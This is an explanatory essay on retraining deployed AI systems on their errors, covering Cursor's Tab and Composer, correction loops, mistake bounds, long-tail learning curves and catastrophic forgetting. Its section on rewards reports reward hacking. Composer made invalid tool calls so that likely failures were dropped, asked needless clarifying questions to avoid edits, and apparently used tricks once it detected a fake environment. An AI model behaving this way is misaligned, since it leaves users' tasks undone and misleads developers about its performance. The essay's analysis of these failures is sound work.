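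In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%, so training pushes the model to make suggestions above that threshold and otherwise show nothing. Releasing a new version and collecting user reactions for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

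The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had previously accepted 30 out of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30, while the number they rejected would fall from 70 to 49. Most of the gain probably came from dropping suggestions that users would have rejected, which would make the editor less distracting but isn't evidence that the model got better at predicting difficult edits.

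Composer, Cursor's coding agent, works on larger tasks. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reported that the team could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the team turns billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, into rewards based on how users responded. It then updates the model's weights and tests the new version for regressions before releasing it.

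The researchers compared versions of Composer in an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions over the same period. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error.

These gains are useful for a product with many users, but small for such a fast cycle. A week fits 33 five-hour cycles, and if each had reduced dissatisfied messages by 1%, the total reduction over the week would have been 28%. Either few cycles went into the tested version, or most cycles produced very little improvement. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say that the training signal is noisy even when the data come from the current model, and that progress requires large batches. They also had to stop Composer from exploiting flaws in the reward.

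Cursor tried to make the signal more precise in a later version. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint at the point where the model went wrong, such as a list of available tools after it tries to use one that doesn't exist. The model then learns to act as it would have with the hint. Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and Cursor gives no separate figure for the effect of the hints.

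### Five updates to a customer-service model

Jiang and colleagues updated their food-delivery model five times between the end of July and early October 2026, about once every two weeks. They tested every version on the same 559 simulated conversations. The share with a confirmed mistake fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, or from 36 conversations to 11. The 95% confidence intervals are about 4.7% to 8.8% before and 1.1% to 3.5% after, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

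The rate fell to 4.35% after the first update, stayed between 4.1% and 4.8% for the next three, and then dropped to 1.97% with the fifth, which used only 280 corrected failures. The team trained four variants of the fifth update and released the one with the best overall score on the 559 conversations, so the final figure is probably slightly too low. But even the variant with the most mistakes had only 16 bad conversations.

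This study is stronger evidence than the maths comparison that error data can do something ordinary data cannot. Before the loop began, the team fine-tuned the model on records of past conversations, which raised the share of simulated cases it completed successfully from 79.0% to 93.0% but also raised the share with a confirmed mistake from 5.59% to 6.42%. The five rounds of correction then added only about 1 percentage point to successful completions but removed more than two thirds of the conversations with confirmed mistakes. The argument for DAgger predicts this pattern, since the records came from another system's conversations. However, the researchers didn't test whether an equal amount of additional ordinary data would have had the same effect.

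The model became unusable when the team fine-tuned it directly on the 280 corrected answers instead of having it learn from the better-informed copy of itself.

Customers' ratings improved less clearly. The new model shared the traffic with GPT-5.4, the commercial model it was meant to replace, so the researchers could compare satisfaction over the same period. The new model began 4.6 percentage points behind and ended 1.7 points ahead, but that lead is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.47). The researchers conclude that the two models had reached parity. During those weeks they also changed the software around both models, which doesn't bias this comparison but may account for some of the change between versions.

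### Two results from medical imaging

Medical researchers have reported much smaller gains. *Hybrid intelligence in medical image segmentation* describes an experiment with MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images. The researchers flagged the cases with the worst outlines and retrained the model on them. They measured its outlines with the Dice score, which is F1 calculated over pixels, so a score of 1 means that the model and the expert marked exactly the same area.

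After one cycle with the five hardest cases, the Dice score was 0.9473. A second cycle with three more raised it to 0.9479. When the researchers looked more broadly at extra cases and cycles, they found no further improvement in Dice, and the outlines' boundaries got worse. Eight cases are very few, and a model that already scores around 0.95 has little left to gain.

A low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain either. *Developing an artificial intelligence tool for detecting fractures of child abuse* tested BoneView, a program that finds fractures in X-rays, on children under five. BoneView's AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a fracture than to one without, was 0.46. Guessing gives 0.5. The researchers retrained the program on 526 sets of X-rays and tested it on 132 others.

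The AUC rose to 0.55, which is barely better than guessing. The 95% ranges, 0.38 to 0.57 before and 0.48 to 0.66 after, overlap so much that the true gain could be close to zero. The retrained program detected fractures in 52% of the cases that had them, up from 44%. The study shows that a few hundred correctly labelled examples may not be enough for a difficult task, but it doesn't test a correction loop, because the training data were newly labelled X-rays rather than a log of the program's errors.

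### What predicts a large gain

A low starting score helps when the model lacks something that a small amount of training can supply. Atreja and colleagues ran Pioneer Agent on two models with the same set of multiple-choice science questions, this time starting from a description of the task instead of a log. The smaller model, Llama 3.2-3B, went from 5.3% to 72.6%. Qwen3-8B went from 91.7% to 93.3%, after its first round of training lowered its score to 87.8%. Qwen3-8B had fewer errors to fix, but training also removed a smaller share of them, 19% compared with about 71% for the smaller model.

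Llama 3.2-3B first scored 5.3% on four-choice science questions, well below the 25% or so expected from random guessing, so a lack of scientific knowledge can't be the only cause. The model often wrote new questions instead of choosing an answer. One round of training raised its score to 48.1%, and much of this gain must have come from learning to answer in the required form. On a set of trivia questions, the same model rose from roughly zero to 48.6% and then stalled. The agent attributed 89% of the remaining failures to facts the model didn't know, which more practice at answering questions wouldn't supply.

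Gains also tend to be larger when someone can check the answer. A program can instantly verify that a request to translate a sentence belongs in the translation category. A deleted Composer edit is harder to interpret, since the programmer might have deleted it because it was wrong or because the plan for the project changed. Jiang and colleagues decided not to train on customer satisfaction for the same reason. Most customers never leave a rating, and those who do may be rating the food or a late courier. They trained on individually verified corrections instead, and the clearest improvement was in the rate of confirmed mistakes.

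The third condition is a stable task, meaning that the inputs and the right answers stay much the same after training. In *Introducing SWE-Check*, Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) describe a model that looks for bugs in new code. They trained it by RL on old code changes whose bugs people had later found and fixed, so the right answers were known. On held-out examples from the same source as the training data, their model trailed Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger general-purpose model, by 0.09 in F1 before training and matched it afterward. On bugs from the private code of Cognition, one of the two companies involved, training narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29.

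The model therefore improved more on the unfamiliar code, by 0.20 compared with 0.09, probably because it had started so far behind. But it caught up only on the familiar kind. A deployed system can face a similar change within a single company. The food-delivery business regularly revises its rules, such as those on refunds, and Jiang and colleagues have not yet measured how well a trained model follows a rule that changes after its last update.

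## Why the gains come quickly and then slow down

Atreja and colleagues trained a small model on science questions. It gained 43 points in the first round of training and nothing in the last five. The early gains and the later slowdown have different causes.

### Learning only from mistakes

The perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, learns entirely by correcting errors. It sorts inputs into two classes. Each input is a list of numbers, x, and the program keeps a list of weights, w, of the same length. It multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the sign of the total, w·x, decides the class. If the answer is right, the weights stay as they are. If it is wrong, the program applies the rule

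new w = old w + y × x

where y is +1 if the input belongs to one class and −1 if it belongs to the other.

Suppose the shop's program only has to choose between refunds (+1) and deliveries (−1), and checks only whether a message mentions money and whether it mentions a parcel. A message about money alone is (1, 0) and belongs with refunds, while a message about a parcel alone is (0, 1) and belongs with deliveries. "My parcel never came and I want my money back" is (1, 1) and belongs with refunds. The weights start at (0, 0), and a total of 0 counts as a mistake. The program goes through the three messages in order and gets all of them wrong on the first pass, so its weights become (1, 0), then (1, −1), then (2, 0). On the second pass it gets only the parcel message wrong, which changes the weights to (2, −1), and from then on it gets all three right.

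It made four mistakes, and a theorem from the early 1960s guarantees that it could never have made more than ten. Suppose that no input is longer than R, and that some dividing line through the origin separates the classes and stays at least a distance γ, called the margin, from every input. The perceptron then makes at most

(R/γ)²

mistakes. In the example, R is √2, the length of (1, 1), and the best line has a margin of 1/√5, or about 0.45. The bound is therefore 2 × 5 = 10.

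The proof compares w·u with the length of w, where u is the unit weight vector that gives the best dividing line. Every correction adds at least γ to w·u, so after M mistakes w·u is at least Mγ. Corrections happen only when w·x has the wrong sign or is 0, so each one adds at most R² to the squared length of w. After M mistakes, the length of w is therefore at most R√M. Since w·u can't exceed the length of w, Mγ ≤ R√M, and so M ≤ (R/γ)².

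The bound doesn't depend on the number of messages, so the shop could process a million messages of these three kinds, in any order, and the program would still make at most ten mistakes. The margin matters much more, because a margin one tenth as wide allows a hundred times as many mistakes.

The guarantee holds only if a clean line divides the two kinds of message. If staff sent identical messages to refunds one day and deliveries the next, the program would go on making mistakes forever. The bound limits how many mistakes the program makes, not how long it takes to make them. If no customer mentions a parcel until March, the program can't make a mistake on that word and learn from it before then.

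Deep networks have no comparable guarantee, but pre-training probably helps them in a similar way. A pre-trained language model converts each message into a long list of numbers, and messages with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. If the lists for refund messages are already far from the lists for delivery messages, a few corrections can be enough to put the dividing line in the right place.

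### Abilities the model already had

A pre-trained model may also be able to do the task already but fail for a superficial reason. Fine-tuning can remove that obstacle quickly, which makes elicitation look like very fast learning. One example is the science-question run, which used a version of Llama 3.2-3B that Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions.

| Round | Main change | Score |
|---|---|---|
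| Before training | None | 5.3% |
| 1 | Examples of answers in the required form | 48.1% |
| 2 | More examples | 61.3% |
| 3 | Worked reasoning written by GPT-4.1 | 68.6% |
| 5 | Worked reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 | 68.9% |
| 6 | The same, with additional validation data | 72.6% |
| 7–11 | More data, more trainable weights or smaller training steps | 68.7–72.4% |

The first two rounds produced 56 of the 67 points gained. Atreja and colleagues describe both rounds as format learning in one place, but credit the second to the additional data in another. Either way, the model probably learned little science in those rounds. Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* model card, which also covers the 3B version, lists a score of 69.1% on the same benchmark for the same model without this training, when the prompt includes 25 examples. Those examples only showed the model what an answer should look like, without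 changing its weights.

At face value, the model could have gained 64 of the 67 points without any training. Meta scored the answers differently, so the remaining 3 or 4 points are too few to interpret. The agent also kept the best of eleven attempts, which probably inflates the final 72.6% a little. Even so, 5.3% was almost certainly a poor measure of what the model could do.

Prompting doesn't always help this much. With five examples in its prompt, the same model solved about 8% of school-level maths problems, and the agent used 7,473 training examples to raise that to 43.7%.

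*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small mathematics model trained by RL on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. RL on 1,209 problems, including that one, produced the same score.

Training the model on just one other problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, raised the score by about 30 points or more. The last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70. Before training, the model already gave 12.7 in 57.8% of attempts. The answer key had 12.8, which the model gave in 6.3% of attempts, so the reward favoured a slightly wrong answer. This problem seems unlikely to have taught the model enough mathematics to explain such a gain.

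Part of the gain came from fixing the format of the answers. Wang and colleagues found that better formatting may account for most of the improvement from training on some problems, and for a similarly large part with the full set, although the sail problem seems to have contributed something more. They also trained the model without any reward, only encouraging it to vary its choice of words. This raised its MATH500 score by 27 points, even though the training contained no information about which answers were right.

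Training on one problem can still involve many attempts. The model attempted the sail problem 1,024 times at every step. It had mastered the problem before step 100, but its average score on six mathematics tests rose another 3.4 points between then and step 1,540, by which point it had made more than 1.5 million attempts. Nearly every other problem the researchers tried also worked as the single training problem, except those on which the model rarely earned a reward.

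### Whether RL adds new abilities

If RL mainly brings out existing abilities, the model before RL should find the same solutions when given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose an untrained model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 60% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on one attempt has risen from 3.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only A.

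Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained ones caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the untrained model had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

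A solution that turns up once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right, so RL's improvement on the first attempt is valuable even if it adds no new ability. But if it adds none, its gains are probably limited to problems the model could already solve given many attempts. The six RL methods that Yue and colleagues compared all remained well below that limit, so there was still plenty of room to improve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions could raise the limit, which may be why worked reasoning from other models helped with the science questions.

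Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the RL methods of the time and called for better ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position for curriculum RL, which arranges training tasks in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe used RL to train a small model on easier symbol puzzles, which enabled it to solve harder ones that it had failed to solve in over a thousand attempts. The puzzles were artificial, but the result is a clear counterexample to any general ceiling on what RL can teach.

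RL can add abilities, but a large jump early in training is weak evidence that it has. Testing the model before RL, with examples in its prompt and with many attempts per problem, would show how much of the jump came from drawing out abilities the model already had.

### Short lists and long tails

Elicitation runs out once the model is showing what it can do, and this accounts for part of the slowdown. Another part would remain even if a program learned perfectly from every error. Suppose the shop's difficult messages fall into distinct kinds. The program fails the first time it meets each kind, staff fix the problem, and it never fails on that kind again. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a model of this sort. If kind k makes up a share θₖ of the difficult messages, then after n of them the program's expected error rate on the next one is

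E(n) = Σ θₖ(1 − θₖ)ⁿ.

Each term multiplies the chance that the next message is of kind k by the chance that none of the previous n were.

With 50 equally common kinds, every θₖ is 1/50 and the formula reduces to (1 − 1/50)ⁿ. If instead the list of kinds never ends and the k-th most common has a share of 0.61/k², the most common kind makes up 61% of difficult messages, the next 15%, the tenth 0.6% and the hundredth 0.006%. The formula then comes to about 0.69/√n for large n.

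| Difficult messages so far | 50 equal kinds: errors left | Kinds fixed | Endless list: errors left | Kinds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 9 | 21% | 4 |
| 100 | 13% | 43 | 6.9% | 13 |
| 500 | 0.004% | 50 | 3.1% | 30 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 50 | 0.69% | 138 |

Errors fall faster at first on the task with an endless list of error kinds. A few kinds are so common that four fixes remove nearly four fifths of the errors. Someone who saw only the first ten messages would probably mistake it for the easier task. The task with 50 kinds overtakes it after about 140 messages and is practically finished by 500. On the endless list, cutting the error rate tenfold, from 6.9% to 0.69%, takes a hundred times as many messages and about ten times as many fixes.

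Improvement slows because new errors become rarer. With the endless list, staff have 13 errors to correct from the first 100 messages. Once the program has handled 10,000, another 100 messages contain on average 0.7 new errors. The program still learns everything it can from each one. More users would bring in errors faster, which is an advantage for heavily used products such as Cursor's Tab. Developers can also search for rare failures instead of waiting for them.

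Reading the two-letter codes of the 50 American states is a closed task. The list is finite, so a program can eventually learn all of it, including the rarer codes. Reading customer messages is an open task, since people can always write something new. Hutter illustrates the difference with the first 20,469 words of a book, in which more than half of the distinct words appear only once. A program that had to memorise a label for each word would get only one example of most of them.

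The passage contains a finite number of different words, so in principle the task has an end. But for a long time its learning curve looks much like that of an endless list, and the error falls faster only later. The early part of a curve therefore can't show whether a task has an end.

Some tails are much longer than the one in the table. Hutter shows that if the share of the k-th kind falls in proportion to 1/k^(1+α), the error rate falls in proportion to 1/n^β, where

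β = α/(1 + α).

The table uses α = 1, which gives β = 1/2, so halving the error rate takes four times as many messages. With α = 0.1, β is 1/11, and halving the error rate takes 2,048 (2¹¹) times as many. If each kind's share is instead a fixed fraction of the one before, the error rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. Hutter notes that experiments with large neural networks had found values of β below 1/2, which means slower progress than in the table. Those networks were trained on large general datasets, so the values may not apply to correction loops.

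Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", though he thinks it captures a true reason for the observed curves. The model memorises examples without generalising from them. In a real system, a correction for one kind of message may also fix several related kinds, which would speed up progress, or it may break something that worked before. The basic model also assumes every message has one right answer. If staff would disagree about 1 message in 100, no amount of correction can remove the resulting errors, and the error curve flattens out above zero.

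### The cost of another nine

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only one nine. A system that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three, so each further nine removes nine tenths of the remaining failures. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called this progression a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He judged that each nine takes the same amount of work.

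For a closed task, the model predicts that each nine takes the same amount of work. With 50 equally common kinds, that is about 114 difficult messages. On the endless list, the program reaches its first nine after about 48 messages and 9 fixes, its second after about 4,800 messages in total and 86 more fixes, and its third after about 480,000 messages in total and 860 more fixes.

For each further nine to take the same amount of work on such a list, each fix would have to take about a tenth of the labour it took for the previous nine, or cover about ten times as many kinds of error. Engineers would also have to find the rare cases without the work of going through a hundred times as many encounters. This could happen if a growing fleet of cars recorded failures automatically, or if engineers found better ways to search for them. The correction loop in the model doesn't produce any of these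 savings by itself, because its fixes improve the program at the task without reducing the work needed for the next fix.

The Technium's *The March of Nines* attributes the constant-work rule to "workplace folklore" and reports that some technologists believe each nine takes ten times as much work as the last. The long-tail model gives the same factor of ten if every fix takes equal labour. *The March of Nines* argues that whether the work stays constant or grows tenfold, the next nine requires a new method because more of the same work won't reach it. It also estimates that human drivers have about one injury-causing collision per million miles. A self-driving program that matched that rate would give its developers only about one such error per million miles to learn from.

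Karpathy's rule is an engineer's estimate. He was unsure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three in his five years there, and he didn't specify which failures he was counting or how he measured the work. Two or three such data points aren't enough to tell whether each nine takes the same amount of work or slightly more than the last.

Patel objected that self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which today's general models supply from the start. This would help most with rare cases, such as a person waving in the road. If a model already understands what the person wants, developers don't have to log a failure and correct it. Karpathy wasn't sure how much work this saves developers, because language models still make many mistakes and have gaps to fill.

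## How training on errors can make a system worse

A system retrained on its errors can do worse than the version it replaces. Some of the corrections may be wrong, training on new cases may change answers that were right, or the reward may measure something other than how well the system does the job.

### Bad corrections

Atreja and colleagues measured how bad corrections affected Qwen3-8B on school-level maths problems. They trained the model on clean data, then added three batches of about 440 logged problems. They had altered many of these problems, some harmlessly and others in ways that ruined the example. The share of ruined examples rose from 15% in the first batch to 25% in the second and 40% in the third.

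One model was retrained on all the examples, with the patchy labelling a busy team might manage. About 30% of the altered failures got no correction, so the model trained on its own wrong answers. About half of the ruined examples got a wrong correction, and a fifth got a right one by chance. Pioneer Agent managed the other model's training. It left out the ruined examples, trained the model on the harmlessly altered ones, and could train it twice per batch. If the score fell, it restored the previous version.

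| Training data so far | Ruined share of new batch | Retrained on everything | Pioneer Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 0% | 71.6% | 75.9% |
| First batch added | 15% | 62.6% | 77.6% |
| Second batch added | 25% | 63.3% | 79.1% |
| Third batch added | 40% | 64.7% | 81.2% |

Retraining on everything lowered accuracy by 6.9 points overall. The whole drop came with the first batch, when only 15% of the examples were ruined, and accuracy then rose slowly as that share grew. A fairly small number of bad examples was apparently enough to cause the drop.

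Wrong labels may not have been the main cause. In the team's comparison with perfect corrections, a model trained on all the logs still scored about 7 points below one trained on ordinary examples, almost the same loss. The tests were probably not identical, but the similar losses suggest that ruined questions do harm even when carefully labeled.

Pioneer Agent discards any version that does worse, so its score could not have fallen, whatever the data. Only its rise of 5.3 points is informative. Of the final 16.5-point gap between it and the other model, 4.3 points existed before any ruined example arrived, and 6.9 are the other model's losses, which a team could have avoided by keeping that model's first version. The remaining 5.3 points are gains that Pioneer Agent made from the noisy logs.

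The experiment covered six other combinations of task and model, and Atreja and colleagues summarise the results as naive retraining degrading by up to 43 points. That figure is the final gap between the two models on a set of trivia questions, and most of the gap was there from the start. The model retrained on everything fell only from 34.0% to 33.1%. On science questions, retraining on everything raised the score from 52.9% to 55.8%.

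The synthetic logs also made filtering easier than it would be in a shop. The researchers knew how they had altered each problem, and an example query they published sorts the failures by alteration. With a real log, the agent has to judge from the text alone whether an example is safe to learn from, and it will sometimes be wrong.

Real logs contain bad corrections. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes a system that answers maintenance questions on a Bosch production line by looking up past incidents. Over eight months, users flagged 529 of its 10,664 answers as doubtful, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400 of those were wrong. The experts did not find the other 129 incorrect, about a quarter of the flagged answers. A loop that treated every flag as an error would have tried to correct those answers too.

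The log probably also missed errors, since the experts reviewed only the answers users had flagged. If 4% of the unflagged answers were wrong, the log contained only half of the system's mistakes.

### Why one fix moves other answers

Training on correct examples can still make a model worse. After Pioneer Agent had repaired the request-sorting model, three failures remained, one of which was a labelling mistake in the benchmark. The agent added 17 training examples aimed at the other two. The model's score then fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, a net increase of about four errors, so the agent restored the earlier version.

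The small perceptron that chose between refunds (+1) and deliveries (−1) can fail in the same way. Its final weights were 2 for mentions of money and −1 for mentions of a parcel. Suppose the shop adds a third check, for mentions of damage, with a starting weight of 0. "My parcel arrived damaged" is encoded as (0, 1, 1) and belongs with refunds, but its total is −1, so the program sends it to deliveries. The correction adds (0, 1, 1) to the weights, making them (2, 0, 1), and the message then goes to refunds. But the total for a message that mentions only a parcel, which the program used to handle correctly, rises from −1 to 0, which counts as a mistake.

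In general, a correction on input x changes the total for another input x′ by

y(x · x′).

With yes-or-no features like these, the change is zero only if the two inputs have no feature in common. Because a neural network shares weights across inputs, almost any two inputs overlap to some degree. When the damage is severe, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) explains that it happens when tuning to new examples destroys the settings that had produced right answers to the old ones.

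Replaying old examples moves the weights in the opposite direction. If the shop's program alternates between the two parcel messages, its weights reach (2, −1, 2) after three more corrections, and it then sends all four kinds of message to the right team.

In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) measured how far such side effects spread in language models. Some updates adapted a model to a field such as medicine, and others taught it a new rule. Before each update, the researchers specified which questions it was supposed to affect. They then compared the old and new models' answers to 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. Only about 7–36% of the answers that changed were ones the update was meant to change, even though the researchers had trained just a small set of added weights.

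Most of this again didn't show up in average accuracy. One medical update raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points but changed 9.9% of the answers there. The published figures imply that about 4.4% of all answers outside medicine went from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong, while the remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another.

### How much a system forgets

A system can completely lose what it learned earlier if the new training data include none of the old data. *DRAP* (2026) fine-tuned a robot's control program on one set of tasks after another. The program learned each new set, but its success on earlier sets fell towards zero. In *CL3DOD* (2026), a program that detects objects around a car learned new types of object in stages, and after the third stage it no longer detected any of the earlier types. Freezing the old weights and training only new ones largely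 preserved its ability to detect the earlier types, but the program then learned the new types poorly.

Replay delayed forgetting in a parking simulation. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained three kinds of agent to park perpendicular to the road, then switched them to diagonal parking after 500,000 steps. Two soon lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking. The third trains on a store of past attempts, so it kept practising the old manoeuvre while the store still held examples of it. Its performance began to drop only at around 1.25 million steps.

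Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing even a fraction of the old training examples into the new ones. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) adapted a model that predicts airflow around cars to a new task. Compared with no replay, mixing in 10% of the old examples cut the model's errors on the old task by 16–21%, nearly half of the 36–42% reduction from mixing in all of them.

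Some businesses can't keep old data, perhaps for privacy reasons. MCML, a German research centre for machine learning, lists among its publications a method called ReCL, which uses the model itself as a memory of what it learned earlier. Its developers tested it on data from a Bosch machining process and report large gains over existing methods.

Replay protects only what somebody stored, and an update can go wrong in ways other than forgetting. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) took two programs that plan a car's path and updated each on seven groups of real driving logs, one group at a time. They then scored the programs' driving in simulation from 0 to 1.

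| Version | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed version, before the updates | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| Updated, all weights trained | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| Updated, only small added modules trained | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| The same, with replay | 0.454 | 0.828 |

Replay recovered part of the lost performance for PlanTF and all of it for Diffusion Planner. Yet none of the 24 runs in the main set of experiments, which also varied the random seed and the order of the groups, measurably beat the deployed version. When training could change all of PlanTF's weights, the updated model failed 19 of the 32 test scenarios that it had passed before and passed 4 that it had failed. Reversing the order of the groups raised the final score of Diffusion Planner with added modules and no replay from 0.318 to 0.776.

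On average, PlanTF drove worse on each group of scenarios immediately after training on that group, so much of its loss was not forgetting in the usual sense. One likely reason is the problem that DAgger addresses, since the logs recorded only what human drivers did. The updated PlanTF scored lower than the deployed version in simulated driving in all 12 runs, even though it matched the recorded paths more closely in half of them. A team that tested only against recorded paths would have released several of these versions as improvements.

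### Which training forgets less

Training a model on its own attempts seems to change its unrelated behavior less than training it on examples from other sources. Usama and Qadir cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues that found less forgetting with such training. In Usama and Qadir's own tests, nearly every type of update changed unrelated answers several times as often as numerical noise did. The exception was RL with automatically checked answers on models that were already strong. This may be partly because there was little to learn, since GRPO changes nothing when every attempt in a group succeeds.

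Across 256 trained versions, the share of unrelated answers that changed rose closely with KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's (rank correlation 0.94). The link is unsurprising, since an answer can't change unless the probabilities do, but it gives developers a quantity to control during training.

Usama and Qadir used anchoring to limit unwanted changes. While the model learned the new material, they also trained it to reproduce the old model's decisions on unrelated questions. This cut unwanted changes by a factor of three to seven for several kinds of update. Large intended changes survived, although one of two models lost part of a small gain in medicine. Replay and smaller training steps worked less well on updates that taught a rule, because they either left many unrelated answers changed or removed much of the intended effect.

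Anchoring doesn't require correct answers, because it uses the old model's outputs as targets. It therefore preserves the old model's mistakes too, and a later round of training has to correct them.

### Rewards that favour avoiding the task

RL adds the risk of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Cursor's Composer.

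Cursor's Composer model calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally dropped an attempt from the training data if it contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a dropped attempt could never earn a negative reward.

Cursor hasn't published Composer's full reward, but the simplified one for Tab (0.75 for a success, −0.25 for a failure) illustrates the incentive. A proper attempt at a task with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.15, while an attempt dropped because of a broken call counts as zero. A broken call therefore has the higher expected reward when the chance of success is below 25%, the same threshold below which Tab stops making suggestions. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back in those cases, but a broken call from Composer left the user's task undone.

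Training never penalized broken calls, so when penalties made failed attempts less likely, broken calls could become more likely. This can happen without the model planning it. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other case, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and code it didn't write could not lower its score. Cursor didn't want to eliminate these questions, since some are useful, but the reward never made asking another one a bad choice. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

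Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users want their work done, so each attempt to cheat in effect produces a bug report.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, says the model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. This is a weakness of simulations, and training on real use removes the difference the model detects.

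But Cursor's argument depends, as Jackson and colleagues say themselves, on the reward being one that "truly captures what users want", and in both incidents it didn't. They don't explain how they discovered the broken calls, but monitoring caught the needless questions. A user who gets one extra question has little reason to complain, since the question may be sensible. The problem shows up only in the editing rate across many users.

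Users also miss some failures. They will notice that a program doesn't run, but perhaps not that it has a security hole, so a reward based on their reactions could favour code that only looks finished. Live use gives developers more evidence of reward hacking than a simulation does, if they track some measures that are not part of the reward. Once they add a measure to the reward, training can push the model to exploit it too, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

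### Running the loop quickly

Fast release cycles have a safety advantage. Jackson and colleagues release new versions often, partly so that the training data come from the current model. Data from older versions would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Fast cycles can also hide a slow decline. Suppose that each new version of Composer made edits 2% less often than the one before. No single comparison would look alarming, but after a week of 33 five-hour cycles the editing rate would have fallen by almost half. Developers using fast cycles therefore need to compare each version with a fixed earlier one as well as with its predecessor.

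Atreja and colleagues test each new version on cases from the current and previous rounds, and allow up to two regressions each time. They say this testing means performance never falls from one round to the next, but over ten rounds a model could in principle lose 20 answers without failing a check.

After each update, *PAPER2LLM++* (2026) sets aside up to 50 examples, never trains on them, and tests the system on them after every later update. One set is too small to catch minor damage reliably. If an update breaks 1% of the old answers at random, 50 examples will miss the damage about 60% of the time. After ten updates there can be 500 examples, which would miss it less than 1% of the time.

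Developers can also run the old and new versions side by side on live traffic and count how often they disagree outside the area the update was meant to change. With anchored updates, Usama and Qadir needed between a few hundred and a few thousand unlabelled questions to establish that at most 5% of answers outside that area had changed. Tab receives that many requests in under a second, but a small shop might wait weeks for them. The check works only for outputs that are easy to compare, such as a choice of team. In open-ended chat, processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's replies.

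None of these checks makes the right answers arrive sooner. If Bosch's experts took a week to review a flagged answer, a loop that retrained every five hours would have to use week-old corrections or unverified ones. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) compared ways of deciding when to retrain if the right answers arrive late. A cautious policy based on the likely benefit and cost of retraining did better than common rules of thumb, including a fixed schedule that retrained equally often.

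## When repairs fail to hold: school buses and Go programs

A repair can fix every logged error without breaking anything else, and the system may still fail on the next case that looks slightly different. Waymo's trouble with school buses seems to be an example, though not a clear-cut one. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Drivers there have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop sign on a swing-out arm.

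### From a software update to a federal query

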